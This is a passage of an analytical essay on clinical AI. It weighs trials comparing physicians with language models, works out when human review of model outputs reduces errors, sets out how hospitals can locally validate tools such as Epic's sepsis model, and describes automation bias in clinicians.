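The pattern appears in one set of experiments in the analysis, in which researchers gave people advice from an AI that was 73% accurate on different tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the advice, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the advice, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the AI's.

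These averages support the essay's third premise as a tendency, but they are far from showing that it always holds, because results varied enormously between experiments and many participants were students or paid online workers. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies is more relevant. According to Medical Economics, it found that physicians with AI did no better than the AI alone.

The most cited medical example is a trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues published in 2024. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to OpenAI's GPT-4 and half with only their usual resources. The physicians' median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

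This result is striking, but it rests on only six cases. The physicians could consult GPT-4 but were not asked to check an answer it had already given, so the 16-point gap does not measure the effect of review. Practice might also narrow the gap. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in BMJ Digital Health & AI, points out that many participants in studies like this had never used an advanced generative AI system.

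Goh's trial is also old by the standard that Emanuel and his co-authors apply to other research. epocrates reports that they dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That standard would also count against the 106 experiments, the last of which appeared in mid-2023. They have fairly recent evidence that models diagnose well, but much of their evidence that people worsen the results is older.

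### What the Science study compared

In April 2026 the journal Science published the study that Rodman helped to lead. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested OpenAI's o1 series, models that work through a problem in steps before answering. One experiment used five written cases about management, meaning what to do next for a patient. The median scores were:

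- o1-preview alone: 89%
- GPT-4 alone: 42%
- physicians with GPT-4: 41%
- physicians with their usual resources: 34%

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024 preprint) gave o1-preview's score as 86%, and people still quote that figure. Whether the score is taken as 86% or 89%, the gap between it and the physicians' 41% mostly reflects how much better o1-preview was than GPT-4. The physicians' scores came from an earlier trial in which they used GPT-4, which scored 42% alone. So physicians with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone and somewhat better than physicians without it. The comparison doesn't show how physicians would have done with o1-preview.

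The same study included 76 real patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The o1 model and two experienced physicians each wrote a differential diagnosis from the text of the health record at three stages of the visit. Two other physicians scored the lists and could rarely tell which came from a model. The table shows how often a list included the correct diagnosis or something very close to it.

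| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right in 51 cases and the better physician was right in 42. By the time of admission, the gap had shrunk to two cases. The model was most useful when the least information was available, which is also when a good suggestion can do the most to redirect the investigation.

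This is better evidence than invented cases provide, because nobody had tidied the records. But it leaves out much of the job. The physicians saw only text, whereas a doctor on duty sees the patient. Before they need a diagnosis, emergency doctors often have to decide who must be seen first and who can go home. In a separate set of teaching cases, o1-preview was not significantly better than physicians at including the diagnoses that are too dangerous to miss. *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Brodeur also said the model tends to suggest unnecessary tests. Such tests can harm patients even when the differential diagnosis scores well.

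*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updates the evidence on people working with models. It covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers, nearly all of them new. As in the earlier evidence, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, with only small checks by humans. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which is probably the most useful finding for a clinic. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a hospital would do better to divide a task between doctor and model than to have the doctor repeat the model's work.

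### Trials in working clinics

The largest test in real care took place in Kenya, with the Penda Health tool that reviews visits in the background. Penda's earlier study with OpenAI covered nearly 40,000 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether patients had better outcomes in a randomized trial (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The trial ran from April to July 2025 in 16 clinics, with 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and see patients on their own. The tool used GPT-4o (Michigan Public, 2026).

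The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 2.2% of 4,693 patients whose clinical officer had the tool and 2.0% of 4,654 whose officer did not. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore found no clear benefit, though it could not rule out a small one. Experts were more likely to rate the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the officer had the tool. Ranji cites this trial as an example of the gap between process and outcome.

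Failures were rarer than the researchers had expected, which made a modest benefit hard to detect. For deaths or hospital admissions, detecting modest differences would have taken more than 100,000 patients. The clinics already audited their care closely, so the tool may have had less to correct than it would elsewhere. The trial is good evidence about decision support with a 2024 model, but it can't show whether autonomous use would have been better or worse, because it had no group in which the model acted alone.

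Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticises a study that compared AI with doctors on real online urgent care visits. Most patients had simple respiratory or urinary complaints, yet the AI was not confident enough to make a recommendation in 21% of cases. Its accuracy on the other 79% doesn't show how it would do if it had to handle every patient.

### When review does more good than harm

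None of these studies directly measured the two things that determine whether review is worthwhile: how many of the model's errors the reviewer repairs, and how many of its correct outputs the reviewer spoils. Suppose a model is wrong in a share e of cases. A reviewer repairs a share r of those errors and spoils a share s of the correct outputs. The repairs remove e × r from the error rate, and the spoilt outputs add (1 − e) × s. Review therefore lowers the error rate only if

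e × r > (1 − e) × s

Suppose a model is wrong in 8% of cases, and a doctor who reviews its outputs corrects half of its errors. In 1,000 cases, the model makes 80 errors and she corrects 40. If she also changes more than 40 of the 920 correct outputs (4.3%) to wrong answers, patients would be better off without her review. If she changes 3% of them, total errors fall from 80 to about 68, but if she changes 6%, they rise to about 95.

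The limit gets stricter as the model improves. For a reviewer who still repairs half of the errors, it changes as follows:

| Model's error rate | Most correct outputs the reviewer can spoil |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 8% | 4.3% |
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% |

Emanuel was describing the case in the last row when he told Southwick that doctors who correct an AI that is right 99.9% of the time can introduce errors of their own. At that accuracy, a reviewer who makes more than about one in 2,000 correct outputs wrong adds more errors than they remove.

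The rule is easier to apply to a single case when written as r/s > (1 − e)/e. A doctor's decision to override is in effect a test for model error, and r/s is its likelihood ratio. With an error rate of 8%, the odds that the model is right are 11.5 to 1 before she looks at the case, so her reason for overriding has to be more than 11.5 times as common when the model is wrong as when it is right. A vague feeling that the answer is odd is unlikely to meet that threshold, but an allergy missing from the model's input could easily meet it.

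The rule leads to opposite decisions for the two tasks in Vaccaro and colleagues' example. The AI alone was right 73% of the time on both. On the bird task, accuracy rose to 90% when people worked with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. On the hotel-review task, accuracy fell to 69%, so they must have changed at least 5.5% of its correct answers to wrong ones. If they also corrected half of its errors, that share was 24%.

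The Kenyan trial allows a rough check of this limit in a clinical setting. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and rated 918 as safe and appropriate. Clinical officers disregarded 232 of the 1,000. Even if those included all of the other 82, the officers disregarded at least 150 sound alerts, or 16%. When 8.2% of advice is wrong, even a reviewer who catches every error rejects more sound advice than bad if they reject over 8.9% of the sound advice. By this measure, officers who were free to ignore alerts lost more good advice than they avoided bad advice. But the alerts appeared only when the tool disagreed with the officer, and some of the plans that officers kept may have been good enough, so following every sound alert might not have changed how patients fared.

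The rule assumes that all errors are equally bad. Suppose instead that the repaired errors are missed cancers, the spoilt outputs are needless biopsies, and a missed cancer counts as much as nine needless biopsies. The limit for the hypothetical doctor then rises from 4.3% to 39%. The case for reviewing a model's "all clear" can therefore be much stronger than the model's accuracy alone would suggest.

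The rule also treats r and s as fixed, but a hospital can change both. Emanuel's prediction that review will become harmful holds if doctors keep overriding at the same rate while the model improves. If they learn to override only on strong evidence, s falls, but r may fall too because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence.

### Choosing a role for a given task

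Because the answer depends on these quantities, a hospital shouldn't choose one role for "AI" as a whole. For each task, it has to find out whether the model or its own staff are more accurate with its own patients. If the staff are more accurate, the model should advise, and the experiments suggest that clinicians and the model together may be more accurate than either alone. If the model is more accurate, the hospital needs estimates of r and s to tell whether clinician review helps, and it can't get them from a comparison with physicians in Boston or one that uses simulated patients.

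Whether a model should advise or decide depends on how much its errors overlap with the doctor's, as well as on which of them is more accurate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is wrong in 8% of yes/no cases and a doctor in 12%, and that their errors are unrelated. They disagree in about 18% of cases, and the model is right in 61% of those disagreements. If the doctor always went with her own answer, the error rate would rise from 8% to 12%. But if the hospital sent every disagreement for a further test that gave the right answer, the only errors left would be the cases where both were wrong, about 1%. The doctor's disagreement is therefore useful as a reason to test further, but not as a reason to overrule the model. Most of this benefit disappears if she and the model tend to miss the same cases.

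It also matters whether anyone will catch an error in time. A slightly wrong insulin dose shows up in the next blood sugar readings, and the patient can correct it. A patient wrongly told that a mole is harmless may not come back until the cancer has spread. A hospital can give a model more freedom to decide when the next step in care will expose its mistakes, but should be more cautious when a wrong answer would end the investigation.

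Sometimes the clinician has information that the model doesn't. Michigan Public describes a Kenyan clinical officer, Njeri, who credits an AI tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. But she heard the murmur through a stethoscope, which a tool that reads typed notes could not have done. When the deciding facts come from an examination or a conversation, the clinician has to stay involved at least long enough to collect them. Whether she should also make the final decision is a separate question, since the model may weigh the facts better once it has them.

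Other choices depend on what the patient wants. A man with a slow-growing prostate cancer may prefer regular checks to an operation that could leave him incontinent, while another man with the same scan can't bear to leave the cancer in place. A model may estimate each man's risks better than his doctor can, and it may identify the treatment that guidelines favour. But the level of risk that justifies treatment depends on how bad each outcome would be for the patient, which he is best placed to judge. In such cases a model can settle the risk estimate, but the patient should decide on treatment with someone who can talk it through with him.

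## Testing a model before it is used on patients

A hospital needs to test a model with its own patients, equipment and workflow, which is called local validation. The developer tested the model on patients elsewhere, so the hospital can't tell from the developer's figures whether the model will be more accurate than its own staff. The best-documented case of a model that spread without enough local validation involves sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs and can kill within days.

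### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, an electronic health records company, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model uses data in each patient's record to give the patient a new score every 15 minutes. A high score triggers an alert so staff can look for sepsis and start antibiotics early.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the scores from 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. Their figures give this table:

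| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and 88% of its alerts were false. Its AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. Doctors had also spotted many of the cases it caught. Only 183 flagged patients had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics, so about one alert in 38 could have improved on ordinary care.

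Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic disputed the conclusions, objecting that the researchers had set a low threshold, which produces more false alarms. That is true, but at a higher threshold the model would have missed even more than the 67% of cases it did miss. Epic also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which linked the system to a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis.

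Epic had reported much better accuracy, partly because it defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to a health system or its patients.

Another problem was that the model's inputs included antibiotic orders, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. When a 2024 study by Kamran and colleagues counted only the scores from before treatment began, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance (cited in Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*).

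Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had each retrained it. To compare the sites, the researchers found the cutoff score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

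| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the original at every site. On the same patients, the original had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. But the right threshold varied so much between sites that if Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many more cases than Emory did.

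The researchers also excluded some patients from the 60% figure. The model needs a blood count to give a reliable score in the first hour, and 30% of patients with sepsis at Michigan met the definition in that hour without a blood count. If those patients are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of all the sepsis at Michigan.

By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organizations were still using the first.

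### Why no model is simply "validated"

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that a model can never be validated once and for all. Developers nevertheless often describe a model as validated once it has done well on patients from a second hospital.

Patients differ from place to place. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. Every model in the study separated malignant from benign tumours better at the cancer centres.

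Measurements also differ between hospitals. One model appeared to detect hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched patients on scanner type and how urgently the doctor had ordered the X-ray, it fell to 0.52. The model had apparently learned which scanners and orders were associated with fractures, and those patterns could be quite different in another hospital.

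The third reason is that patients, treatments and record-keeping change over time, so a good result from 2019 may not hold in 2026.

Van Calster and colleagues also describe a test of a model that predicts deaths from COVID-19, using 24 groups of patients across 16 countries. On average, the number of deaths was 65% of what the model predicted. In a new group, it could be anywhere from 23% to 189%. A doctor using such a model in a new hospital would not know whether to lower or raise its risk estimates.

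Testing is still useful, because a model that has done well in dozens of varied hospitals is much more likely to work in a new one than a model tested in a single place. But describing a model as "validated" is incomplete without saying where, in what year and on what kind of patient it was tested.

### The sequence of tests

A hospital can test a model in six steps, starting with the cheapest, so that a poor model fails before the hospital has spent much on it or used it on patients. Most of the steps need a clinician in the specialty, a statistician and an informatician (a specialist in the hospital's data systems).

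| Step | Who leads | What they need to know | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the intended use | Clinician | How staff make the decision now, and at what risk they act | Nobody can name a decision the output would change |
| 2. Check the developer's evidence | Statistician and clinician | Who the test patients were, and how the developer decided which were ill | The only test used the developer's own patients, or the developer won't share the results |
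| 3. Test on local past cases | Statistician and informatician | What the record contained at the moment of each prediction | Accuracy is below a minimum set in advance |
| 4. Run a silent trial | Informatician | How live data differ from stored data | Accuracy drops sharply, or there are more alerts than staff can answer |
| 5. Run a supervised pilot | Clinician, with a safety officer who can halt it | What staff did with each output, and what happened to the patients | Outputs lead to harm, or decisions don't improve |
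| 6. Adopt, restrict or refuse | A committee including all of the above | The earlier results, and who will maintain the model | The benefits don't outweigh the harms for any group of patients |

First, the clinician should write down who will see the model's output, when they will see it, and what they will do differently. "Help with sepsis" is too vague to test. A usable statement would be "When an adult in the emergency department scores 20 or more, the senior nurse examines the patient within 15 minutes and decides whether to call a doctor." The statistician can use this to decide which patients to include and which errors matter, and the informatician can check whether the inputs will arrive in time. If blood counts usually take 90 minutes, a model that needs one can't help with a decision in the first hour.

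### Reading the developer's evidence

The evidence for a model is often weaker than its reported accuracy suggests. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models*, a 2026 review of models for a serious infection in people on home dialysis, found that nobody had tested any of the models on new patients as they arrived or measured the effect on patients' health. *Machine Learning for Predicting Venous Thromboembolism After Joint Arthroplasty* reviewed models for blood clots after joint replacement and found that all of them had a high risk of bias. Some developers had not checked their models' calibration.

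Three checklists set out what researchers should report at different stages, and a hospital can use them as lists of questions for the developer:

- TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers studies that build or test a prediction model. It asks researchers to describe where their data came from, how they defined the outcome and the inputs, how they chose the sample size and handled missing data, and how well the model performed, including its calibration. It also asks what they did about fairness between groups of patients.
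- STARD-AI (2025) covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. It asks how the researchers selected patients, which version of the AI they tested, what reference standard they used and whether the people applying it knew the AI's answer. It also asks for details of the data used to train and test the AI.
- DECIDE-AI (2022) covers the first small studies of decision support with real patients. It asks who the users were and how they were trained, how the tool fitted into their work, how often they followed its advice, and what errors and harms occurred.

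These checklists are standards for reporting and set no minimum for performance, so a paper could satisfy every item and still describe a model that no hospital should use. They are most useful for spotting omissions. For example, a developer who reports an AUC but no calibration may not have checked calibration.

### Making the reference standard

A model's measured accuracy depends on how the illness is defined. Dutta and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's model on the same patients against three common definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 with the definition US hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 with the one used to train the model, and 0.85 with the one used for public health surveillance. The clinicians who will act on the output should therefore choose the definition before anyone sees the results.

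For scans and slides, the usual reference standard is a panel of specialists. At least two of them read each case without seeing the model's output or each other's answers. If they disagree, a third specialist decides, or the readers discuss the case until they agree. The hospital should keep the original answers, because they show how uncertain the reference standard is. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study in which seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia on 100 chest X-rays. All seven agreed on only 52. On 11 of the X-rays they split four to three, so a single vote would have decided whether the model was counted as right.

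A biopsy is more definite, but doctors don't biopsy everyone. Suppose 100 patients in a skin clinic have melanoma and a model flags 80 of them. If doctors biopsy only the flagged moles, the other 20 cancers never enter the data, and the model's sensitivity looks like 100% when it is 80%. To avoid this, the clinic can biopsy every suspicious mole whatever the model's output, or follow the patients with negative results until a missed cancer would probably have become apparent. Follow-up is slow, and some patients will go elsewhere for treatment, so the clinic has to find out what happened to them.

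### Why the judges must not see the output

A test is circular if the people who decide the reference standard have seen the model's output, because the model then influences the answers it is scored against. Suppose that a model and the radiologist who sets the reference standard read 1,000 scans independently and agree on 900, or 90%. If she had seen the model's answers first and changed her reading to match in 60 of the other 100 cases, they would agree on 96%, although the model would be no better.

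The same thing can happen when nobody labels cases by hand. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, a patient counts as having sepsis only if a doctor has ordered cultures and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both, so a patient whose organs are failing for another reason may count as a sepsis case that the model correctly predicted. The researchers acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy. They found no significant change in the sepsis rate after the new version went live, which is somewhat reassuring. All four sites had also used the old version's alerts, so the effect of alerts on doctors was less likely to be new.

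An effective alert can make a model look less accurate than it is. If the model warns that a patient is about to get worse and the staff prevent the decline, the warning looks like a false alarm in the record.

### How many patients a test needs

A test on too few patients can make a poor model look good by luck. The number needed to estimate a sensitivity with 95% confidence is approximately:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

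Here p is the expected sensitivity and d is the margin of error. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, the calculation is 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or about 139. All 139 patients must have the disease, because sensitivity is measured only in people who have it. If 5% of the hospital's patients have the disease, the hospital needs about 139 / 0.05, or 2,780 patients.

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many patients. The hospital should subtract this margin before comparing a result with its minimum. If it needs a sensitivity of at least 85%, a result of 90% in 139 patients only just passes.

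Van Calster and colleagues give a rule of thumb for testing a model: at least 100 to 200 people in the smaller group, usually the patients with the disease. Many published tests fall short. *Predicting short- to medium-term care home admission risk in older adults*, a review of models that predict which older people will move into a care home, found that seven of nine validation studies recorded fewer than 100 admissions.

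The hospital can save work by testing the model on 139 patients with known disease and a random sample of those without it. This gives the sensitivity and specificity, but the statistician has to calculate the predictive values using the true prevalence, because the hospital chose the proportion of patients with the disease. The known cases also leave out patients whose disease nobody recognised, whom the hospital may most want the model to find.

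### Checking groups of patients

A model can perform acceptably on average but poorly in one group, so the statistician should also calculate sensitivity, specificity and calibration by age, sex, ethnicity and any feature likely to affect the measurements, such as the type of scanner. The same precision in each group requires 139 patients with the disease from that group. If a group makes up a tenth of the hospital's patients and has the same 5% prevalence, the total number of patients needed rises from 2,780 to 27,800.

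Comparing two groups takes even more patients, because both estimates are uncertain. With 139 ill patients in each group, the margin of error on the difference in sensitivity is about 7 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 277 ill patients in each group.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second Epic model on 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine in Massachusetts. With an alert threshold of 25, it detected 67.1% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 and 35.2% in those under 34. The younger group had 54 cases, so the true share detected in that group could be anywhere from about 22% to 48%. The results show that the model did worse in the younger group at this threshold, but not precisely how much worse.

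The AUC alone would have suggested the opposite, since it was 0.87 in the younger group and 0.75 in the older one. The model ranked young patients well, but few of them reached a score of 25. A lower threshold for young patients might therefore fix the problem, although it would produce more false alarms.

Tuttle and colleagues describe performance as similar across racial groups, but there were only 77 cases among Black patients, so the sensitivity estimate for that group has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The data don't rule out a difference large enough to matter. When a hospital has too few cases in a group, it should record the model's performance in that group as unknown, and either pool data with similar hospitals or keep monitoring performance in that group after launch.

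### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the model runs on live cases while the hospital hides its output from everyone who treats the patients, so the output can't influence their decisions or the reference standard. The trial also exposes problems that a test on past records misses. A stored record may contain a blood result that reached the system three hours after the sample was taken, or a diagnosis that somebody corrected after the patient went home, but a model running on live cases has neither when it makes its prediction.

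Dutta and colleagues ran such a trial of the second Epic model at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals around Boston. They had retrained the model on about 250,000 visits from 2023. They then used it, without changing its parameters, to score 198,494 new visits between March and August 2024. They also read 35 randomly chosen records to check that their computer queries identified sepsis correctly.

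At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, the model caught 82.4% of sepsis cases, typically 3.4 hours before the patient met the definition. It flagged 21.2% of all visits, and 11.4% of the flags were right. Across the nine hospitals, it flagged about 250 patients a day, of whom about 29 had sepsis. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the staff do with a flag. Nurses might reasonably spend two minutes on each of the 250 patients, but giving all 250 antibiotics would be harmful.

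Alerts are hard to count because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Most evaluations count each patient once, using the patient's highest score. The Tufts model was also running silently, and when Tuttle and colleagues counted this way, they found an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each true one. When they instead checked whether sepsis followed each high score within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. Muting further alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, reduced the AUC to 0.53, since an early false alert could suppress a later true one.

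The eight-hour limit is somewhat too strict, since a warning nine hours ahead may still be useful. Tufts also had not retrained the model on data from its own patients, and the study is a preprint. But the second count is closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift, so a hospital should do both counts.

A silent trial raises an ethical problem if the model flags a danger the doctors have missed. Before the trial starts, the hospital should decide whether someone outside the treating team may look at the most serious flags and warn the doctors. A warning can change the patient's treatment and outcome, so the statistician should mark those cases and analyze the results with and without them.

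### From silence to a supervised pilot

A successful silent trial shows that the model can predict the disease, but not that anyone will make better decisions with it. In a pilot, staff on a few wards see the model's output under close supervision, while similar wards work without it. Choosing the wards at random makes the comparison fairer, because wards that are keen to try the model often differ from the rest in other ways.

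During the pilot, the hospital should measure how staff respond to the model's output and how patients' care changes as a result. For a sepsis model, this includes how many alerts staff answer, how long patients wait for antibiotics, and how many people without sepsis get antibiotics they don't need. If clinicians record their own opinion before they see the output, the hospital can also measure how often they correct the model's errors and how often they wrongly override its correct answers. Specialists who don't know which patients the model was used for should judge the outcomes.

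A pilot will rarely be large enough to detect a change in deaths. Even the Kenyan trial, with more than 9,000 patients, was too small to detect a modest change. Comparing deaths before and after launch is easier but can mislead. Dutta and colleagues describe the only study they knew of that suggested the Epic model might improve outcomes. In that study, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after staff began to get alerts based on the model. They warn that the study identified patients by billing codes, and that staff watching for sepsis may record more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if nobody's care improved.

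The final decision usually sets limits on where and how a model may be used. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. With results like these, a committee might adopt the model in the emergency department, restrict it to a further pilot on the wards and refuse it in intensive care. The committee should record the version, the threshold and the patients covered, and name the person who will monitor the model after launch. If a model fails, the committee should record why, so that nobody has to repeat the work if a vendor offers it again.

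### What US hospitals are asked to do, and who can afford it

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) issued guidance called *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It asks hospitals for seven things:

- policies on AI, a qualified person to lead its use, and regular reports to the board
- protection of patients' privacy, and notice to patients, when appropriate, that AI directly affects their care
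- data security, including limits on what vendors may do with patient data
- regular monitoring of how well the tools work
- confidential reporting of safety problems to an independent organization
- assessment of risks and bias
- education and training for staff

Before buying a tool, the hospital should ask the vendor how it tested the tool for the intended use, how it checked for bias, and whether it will tune or validate the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients. These questions belong to the second and third steps of the sequence.

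The guidance is voluntary. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that the two organizations added detailed playbooks and a voluntary certificate for hospitals in 2026. The certificate covers how a hospital manages AI, not whether any particular product works well, so a certified hospital can still be using a poor model.

The main objection to this testing is cost. In Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?*, Glenn Cohen, a Harvard professor of health law, says people at major hospital systems have told him that properly vetting a complex new algorithm can cost $300,000 to $500,000. Most US hospitals are small community hospitals that can't pay this. If only large hospitals can use AI, patients elsewhere will miss out, and Cohen points out that a good model may help most in those places.

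Small hospitals also have too few patients. Suppose one admits 3,000 people a year, and 3% of them develop sepsis. It would see 90 cases a year and need about 18 months to collect 139.

Cohen thinks hospitals should share their evaluations of models, because much of what one hospital learns would be useful to others and it is wasteful for each to repeat the work and keep the results to itself. The Biden administration proposed "assurance labs", private organizations that would work with the government to test algorithms to agreed standards. Cohen says the Trump administration agrees that there is a problem but has signalled that it dislikes this solution.

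The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest that hospitals reduce the burden by using their existing quality and safety committees, getting help with monitoring from the vendor, and checking tools that drive clinical decisions more often than those that handle paperwork. The vendor's help is cheap, but the vendor has an interest in a good result, so the hospital should at least choose the cases and the reference standard itself.

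Shared testing would solve much of the problem. A shared laboratory could have found that the first Epic model missed most cases of sepsis, and every hospital could have used that result. But no laboratory could have told a particular hospital whether to set the second version's threshold at 14 or 37. A small hospital could therefore rely on others for the expensive test of whether the model works at all, and run its own shorter test to set the threshold. Similar hospitals could pool their cases for this second test, provided each checks that its own results are in line with the group's.

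Even the smallest hospital can run a model silently for two weeks and count the alerts. This needs no reference standard and very little statistics, and it shows whether the staff could keep up with the alerts. If the hospital can't do this and nobody has tested the model on patients like its own, it should wait to use the model, which could make care worse than it is now without anyone noticing.

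## Reading a recommendation without being led by it

A model that has passed its local tests will still be wrong about some patients, and the clinician usually can't tell from the output which ones. She can follow bad advice or reject good advice, and forming her own view before reading the output affects how likely she is to make each mistake.

### Four ways to go wrong

Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, the clinician follows a wrong output. Suppose a 70-year-old woman has palpitations (this case and the next three are invented). The machine recording her heart tracing prints "atrial fibrillation", an irregular rhythm that can cause strokes. Her doctor prescribes a blood thinner without looking closely at the tracing, which shows a normal rhythm with some extra beats. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious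 disease, cites a study of tracings that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the patient got unnecessary drugs for it.

In an error of omission, the clinician misses something because the system didn't flag it. These errors are hard to catch because there is no recommendation to question. For example, software marks nothing on a mammogram, and the radiologist passes over a faint cluster of calcium specks that she would normally have examined. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study of this error, in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. They also spent less time looking at the cancers.

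Anchoring is the tendency to be swayed by whatever information comes first. A pathologist has to estimate what share of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, because below 25% a DNA test may miss a mutation. On his own he would estimate 15%, but after seeing the software's estimate of 40% he settles on 28%, and the laboratory relies on the test when it should not.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite problem. For example, a dermatologist whose software has wrongly flagged two harmless moles as melanoma might ignore its third warning, even though that one is correct. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) cites studies in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people rely on it too little.

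When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far advice moves someone:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The pathologist moved 13 points out of a possible 25, a weight of 0.52. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) explains that moving about halfway is generally reasonable if the advice is independent of one's own estimate. People typically move only about 30% of the way, although general practitioners in one study of cancer risk moved 54%. The pathologist could reasonably move toward the software's estimate, but he should have checked which estimate was more accurate before crossing a threshold that mattered.

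### What the experiments measured

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the other 40 wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct grade.

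| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

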